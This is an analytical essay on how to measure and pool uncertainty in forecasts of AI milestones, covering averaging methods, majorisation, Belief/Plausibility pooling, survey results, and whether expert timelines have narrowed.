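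Different methods still give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. 凤凰网 lists medians of February 2027 from the model restricted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, July 2027 from the trend in AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 from productivity gains that Anthropic's employees reported. Outside the group, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

An earlier median doesn't by itself make a forecast narrower. If Lifland had moved both the median and the 90th percentile two years earlier, they would still be almost 41 years apart. Whether the November forecasts are less uncertain depends mostly on how the late percentiles changed, which we can't tell from the agreement on 2027.

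## Groups of forecasters, and the claim that AI forecasts have narrowed

How much forecasters agree with each other doesn't determine how certain each of them is. Suppose ten people each spread their probability evenly over the years 2027 to 2036, while the ten members of another panel are each certain of a different year in that decade. Averaging the probabilities gives both groups the same pooled forecast, with 10% on each year.

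A claim about a group's uncertainty can therefore refer to the spread within each person's forecast, the spread between people's medians, or the uncertainty of the pooled forecast. For variance there is an exact link. If everyone has equal weight,

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means.

The total is 8.25 squared years for both groups. It comes entirely from the first term in the group that agrees and entirely from the second in the divided panel.

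### Averaging probabilities

For majorisation the link is an inequality. If *K*ᵢ(*k*) is the *k*th running total of forecaster *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that forecaster's weight, then

*K*_pool(*k*) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ *K*ᵢ(*k*) for every *k*.

To see why, take the *k* most likely outcomes in the pool. Their total probability in the pool is the average of their total probabilities in the members' forecasts, and none of those can exceed that member's own *k*th running total. The pool's running totals equal the average of the members' running totals when the members rank the outcomes in the same order, as A and C do. The same argument works for densities, with sets of a given total length in place of *k* outcomes.

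If all the members' forecasts tie, the pool is at least as uncertain as each of them. The pool can't majorise every member unless they all tie with it, but it can be less uncertain than some of them. For example, the average of A and B majorises B. Entropy follows the same pattern, since the pool's entropy is at least the average of the members' entropies. Disagreement can raise the pool's entropy above that average by at most one bit for two equally weighted forecasters, and by at most 1.58 bits for three.

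### Averaging dates

Suppose one forecaster is certain that an AI milestone will arrive in 2027 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2035. Averaging their probabilities gives an even split between the two years, with an entropy of one bit and a standard deviation of four years. Averaging their quantiles means averaging the two dates at every probability level. The result is certainty that the milestone will arrive in 2031, a year both forecasters rule out.

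When we average quantiles, the width of every interval in the pool is the average of the members' widths, so disagreement about the central date does not add to the width. Averaging probabilities gives a pool that is at least as spread out in the convex order as the quantile average, provided the means are finite. This is because both pools have the same mean, and for any convex loss, the loss at an average date is no greater than the average of the losses at the separate dates.

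Majorisation can't always rank the results of averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. If one forecaster spreads probability evenly over a single year and another spreads it evenly over the 19 years centred on that year, averaging their quantiles gives an even spread over ten years. Averaging their probabilities puts 53% on the single year, compared with 10% when averaging quantiles, but takes all 19 years to reach 100%, so neither pool majorises the other.

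Averaging forecasters' probabilities makes sense if one of them has a roughly correct view of how AI will develop and nobody knows which one, while averaging their dates makes sense if they all share the same view and their errors are likely to cancel out.

The method of combining forecasts can matter a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. One question asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), among those who gave years, the median time until a 10% chance of this was 40 years. The mean was about 508,000 years because a few answers were enormous, so averaging the dates does not usefully summarize them.

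Adamczewski used the median instead, which gives the same result whether it is applied to dates or to probabilities. But a median can leave out a large minority. If 51% of experts were certain of 2080 and 49% were certain of 2030, the median forecast would be certain of 2080. For all six milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median forecast was more concentrated than the average of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

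### Inverse mixing

Volodina and colleagues propose another way to combine two forecasts, called inverse mixing, for cases where the two sets of outcomes are separate. With equal weights, it halves every probability, merges the two lists and sorts the result. In one of their examples, two horse races with different runners become a single race. In another, two groups of five colleagues each have a favourite for promotion, with probabilities of 0.577 and 0.730. The combined list has ten people and starts with 0.365 and 0.289. These are the probabilities if a fair coin decides which group the promoted person comes from.

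Inverse mixing fails when both forecasts are about the same outcomes. If two forecasters both publish forecast A, the pooled forecast should be A, but inverse mixing treats "2027–2030 according to the first person" and "2027–2030 according to the second" as different outcomes. The result has eight outcomes and one more bit of entropy than A.

With equal weights, inverse mixing always adds one bit to the average entropy, which is the most that disagreement between two people can add. For exponential waiting times with means of one and two years, which Volodina and colleagues also combine, the average entropy is 1.94 bits and inverse mixing gives 2.94 bits. If both are forecasts of the same milestone, averaging the densities gives only 2.02 bits because the forecasts overlap so much.

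Inverse mixing is still useful as a limit. Merging the duplicate outcomes in its list gives the ordinary average of the probabilities, and merging never makes a forecast more uncertain. The ordinary average therefore lies between inverse mixing and the average of the sorted lists. These are the running totals for A and the soon-or-late version of C:

| Likeliest outcomes counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
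|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort each list, then average | 0.475 | 0.850 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Average period by period | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Inverse mixing (eight outcomes) | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.850 |

The top two rows differ because the forecasters disagree about which periods are likely. The average of the sorted lists leaves out that disagreement, and inverse mixing assumes it is total.

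### Ord's case for a broad forecast

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over dates. Well-informed people disagree so much, he says, that a narrow forecast would mean giving very little chance to some of your peers seeing things more clearly than you do, although this happens half the time. Many of the experts also have broad forecasts. Kokotajlo was known for expecting AI early, but the forecast Ord discusses had an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

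Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord also suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects a much later date, is a reasonable option.

Mixing forecasts means averaging their probabilities, so the inequality partly supports Ord. Disagreement can't make the pool more concentrated than its members are on average. But it may not widen the pool much, and Ord notes that the three experts' forecasts overlap a lot despite their very different medians. Most of the breadth then comes from the experts' own uncertainty, and their disagreement is a weaker reason for a broad forecast than it seems.

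A more basic objection is that people who disagree may have different evidence, in which case combining it should make a forecast narrower. Suppose two forecasters start with no view and study independent evidence. Their forecasts are normal distributions centered on 2030 and 2034, each with a standard deviation of four years. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would forecast 2032, with a standard deviation of 2.8 years. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a standard deviation of 4.5 years. Ord points out that the experts come from different fields and bring diverse insights and evidence. That is a reason to take them all seriously, but also to expect their combined evidence to be more informative than any one expert's. However, AI forecasters rely on many of the same benchmarks and trends, so combining their evidence would probably narrow the forecast far less than in this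 example.

Forecasters may also not deserve equal weight. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which could be a reason to give less weight to forecasts of slower progress. But it's not clear whether people who predict benchmark scores well are also better at predicting the date of a distant milestone. As Epoch AI explains, two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean for real work, and this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. That would help explain why people with earlier and later dates did about equally well in Epoch AI's survey.

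Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. If one expert forecasts AI that can do any remote job and another forecasts AI that has transformed the economy, a mixture of their dates isn't a forecast of either event. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ord's argument applies to the remaining disagreement. It is a good argument against a very narrow forecast, but it doesn't show that 3 to 100 years is the right interval.

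### Keeping a set of forecasts

An analyst can also keep all the forecasts as a set instead of averaging them. Any event then has a lowest and a highest probability. For arrival by the end of 2034, the invented forecasts A, B and C give 80%, 70% and 90%, so the range is 70% to 90%. For the forecasters who are certain of 2027 and 2035, the chance of arrival by 2030 ranges from 0% to 100%, while averaging gives 50%. Unlike the range, the average looks the same as the forecast of a single person who thinks arrival by 2030 has a 50% chance.

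*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, makes a related proposal for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its method works for any yes-or-no question, though the brief is not about dates. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your *Belief* that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are ruled out. A single probability, based on the sides you have seen, would be 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

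Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) correspond to a probability of 25%. Majorisation and every measure of a single forecast treat them as equal, although the second expert reports almost complete ignorance.

The weak point is combining experts' forecasts. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain that an event will happen. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to the event not happening, the result depends on the rule. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part of their evidence and rescales what is left, which gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.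 Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is related to averaging, for experts who have read the same articles.

The forecasters who are certain of 2027 and 2035 disagree completely about arrival by 2030, so Dempster's rule has nothing left to rescale and gives no answer. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, the same as the range for the set. But Lohn warns that combining conflicting experts can produce a Belief and Plausibility that aren't lower and upper bounds on a probability, and lists paradoxical results among the method's shortcomings.

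Sets are also harder to compare than single forecasts. We could call one set less uncertain than another if each of its members majorises every member of the other, but this would leave even more pairs unranked. A planner given a range from 0% to 100% also still has to decide whether to prepare. Keeping the set is most useful for showing readers how much of a pooled forecast's uncertainty comes from disagreement.

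### What surveys and panels report

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. Katja Grace told AlexChalk in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 round the most recent large one. The Forecasting Research Institute collected newer figures in April and May 2026 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports Metaculus's February 2026 forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

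| Forecast | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, averaged probabilities | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2031 (20%) | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
| 2023 survey, averaged probabilities | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2051 (20%) | 2110 | 2843 (80%) |
| 2023 survey, Adamczewski's median | Both questions combined | 2048 (20%) | 2073 | 2103 (80%) |
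| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
| Metaculus, 2026 | AGI, by the site's four conditions | 2029 (25%) | 2033 | – |

The top three rows come from the same survey. The range from 20% to 80% is 79 years for tasks and 792 years for occupations, but 55 years in Adamczewski's version, which combines the two. Combining answers to different questions should, if anything, make a forecast broader. Adamczewski's version is probably narrower mainly because it uses the median.

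The wording of the questions also affects the dates. Adamczewski shows that when respondents had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median answer was 20 years away. When they had to give a probability for fixed dates, the median probability didn't reach 50% until 40 years away.

These medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. In Adamczewski's combined version, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. For occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of around 50% would describe almost nobody's forecast.

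The LEAP dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance. Someone who held all of these median views would put the overall chance of such agreement at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median would fall after 2050 and their 75% date after 2065. The panellists may also take some time to agree after AGI arrives.

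The 2023 range is 79 years and LEAP's is 26, but that doesn't show that experts have become three times as certain. The first range covers 60% of the probability and the second covers 50%. The milestones and the people also differ, one group's probabilities were averaged, and LEAP's dates can't be later than 2100.

### Have AI forecasts narrowed?

Sarma and colleagues, in their report for the research organisation RAND, write that timelines have compressed, meaning that the median dates have moved earlier. This shift does not show whether anyone's forecast has become narrower. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. (Adamczewski's version of the occupations curve puts the median at 2110.)

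The same figures do show one kind of narrowing, because the gap between the two medians fell from 104 years to 69. But the gap didn't narrow in doublings of the wait, since the occupations date was 3.7 times as far away as the tasks date in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. When all the dates move closer in proportion, the gaps shrink in years but the ratios stay the same. A narrowing measured only in years may therefore show only that forecasters expect the milestone sooner.

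In August, Lifland and colleagues said they felt somewhat more confident. Their statement avoids some of these problems because it compares the same three people's views on one milestone, Automated Coder. But it may mean only that they trusted their model more, and they also wrote that they were "still very uncertain". Their three methods agreed on the central dates, but that doesn't show how wide each forecast should be.

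Kokotajlo's median also moved, according to the AI Futures Project, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year, and to November 2027 by August. The median wait therefore fell from nearly four years to 1.2 years. If the waits to all of Kokotajlo's percentiles had shrunk in the same proportion, an 80% interval of ten years in January would have shrunk to about three years by August, but its width in doublings would not have changed. Showing that the interval also narrowed in doublings would require Kokotajlo's January percentiles for the same milestone, under the same assumption of no deliberate slowdown.

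The boldest claim comes from a forum commenter, who inferred that uncertainty about the median date had fallen roughly tenfold between two surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. In a survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, it ran from about 2032 to 2037. The range shrank from more than 75 years to about five, but it measures disagreement between people, so each person's forecast could be as wide as before.

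The commenter attributed the narrowing to a more practical definition of the milestone, which required less than the automation of everything. Another participant thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people, and this seems more likely. The first survey went to thousands of researchers who had published AI papers, and the second to leaders and thinkers in AI safety, who probably read one another's forecasts. The amount of narrowing also depends on the scale used. In doublings of the wait, the range fell from at least 2.1 to about 0.9, a factor of two or three instead of fifteen.

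Better evidence comes from asking the same people the same question twice. LEAP had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's impact on society by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, using the scale where level 8 is a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of these experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so by that measure they agree more than before. The gap between the average ratings of experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the general public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Whether the groups have converged therefore depends on which ones are compared, and none of these figures measures how unsure each person is.

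Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts also moved towards each other. Ord noted in March that since 2023 Kokotajlo's had shifted later and Erdil's earlier. Kokotajlo's has since moved earlier again, so the gap may have grown again unless Erdil's has moved earlier just as fast.

By contrast, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 1 December 2026) argues that predictions about AI are becoming less precise, because its course depends more and more on politics, the economy and culture, which are much harder to predict than technical progress. Nardo's subject is how AI will go in general, which is broader than the date of a milestone. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding could narrow while forecasts of what follows widen.

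There is good evidence that forecast dates have moved earlier, and there are some signs that experts agree with each other more. There is much less evidence that individual forecasters have become less uncertain relative to how long they expect to wait.

### How waiting changes a forecast

Time passing can widen a forecast even when the forecaster learns nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived. The effect depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that the milestone arrives if it hasn't already. This table compares forecasts of the remaining wait today and after five years without an arrival:

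| Forecast today | Median wait now | Median wait in five years | 80% interval now | 80% interval in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over ten years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 8 years wide | 4 years wide |
| Exponential with a mean of five years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 11 years wide | 11 years wide |
| Long-tailed, with survival chance 5/(5 + *t*) | 5 years | 10 years | 44 years wide | 89 years wide |

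An even spread has a fixed end date, so its hazard rate rises as that date approaches. An exponential forecast has a constant hazard rate, so the remaining wait has the same distribution however much time has passed. The long-tailed forecast comes from a constant but unknown rate, so each year without an arrival is evidence that the rate is low and makes a long remaining wait more likely.

Whenever the hazard rate falls over time, the remaining wait becomes more dispersed at every quantile. Its density at the *u*-quantile is (1 − *u*) times the hazard rate there, and after more waiting that quantile falls at a later date, when the hazard rate is lower. Because the dispersive order implies majorisation, uncertainty in years doesn't fall under any Schur-concave measure. Measured in doublings, the long-tailed forecast keeps the same width.

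For a list of periods the result is less clear-cut. Suppose a forecast gives four periods the probabilities (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). If the first period passes without an arrival, the other three become equally likely, and the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.58 bits. But majorisation can't rank the new forecast as more uncertain, because one of the four outcomes is now impossible.

This rise is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view that new data should reduce uncertainty on average. There was a 70% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first period and leave no uncertainty, so the expected entropy after that period was only 0.48 bits. People keep forecasting the milestone only if it hasn't arrived, so their forecasts show the rise and not the average.

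A fair test of narrowing would therefore compare a new forecast with what the old one implies after the time that has passed. For the long-tailed forecast, a year of waiting would by itself raise the median from five years to six and widen the interval from 44 years to 53. If the forecaster publishes the same median and interval a year later, they must have learned something that made the forecast narrower.
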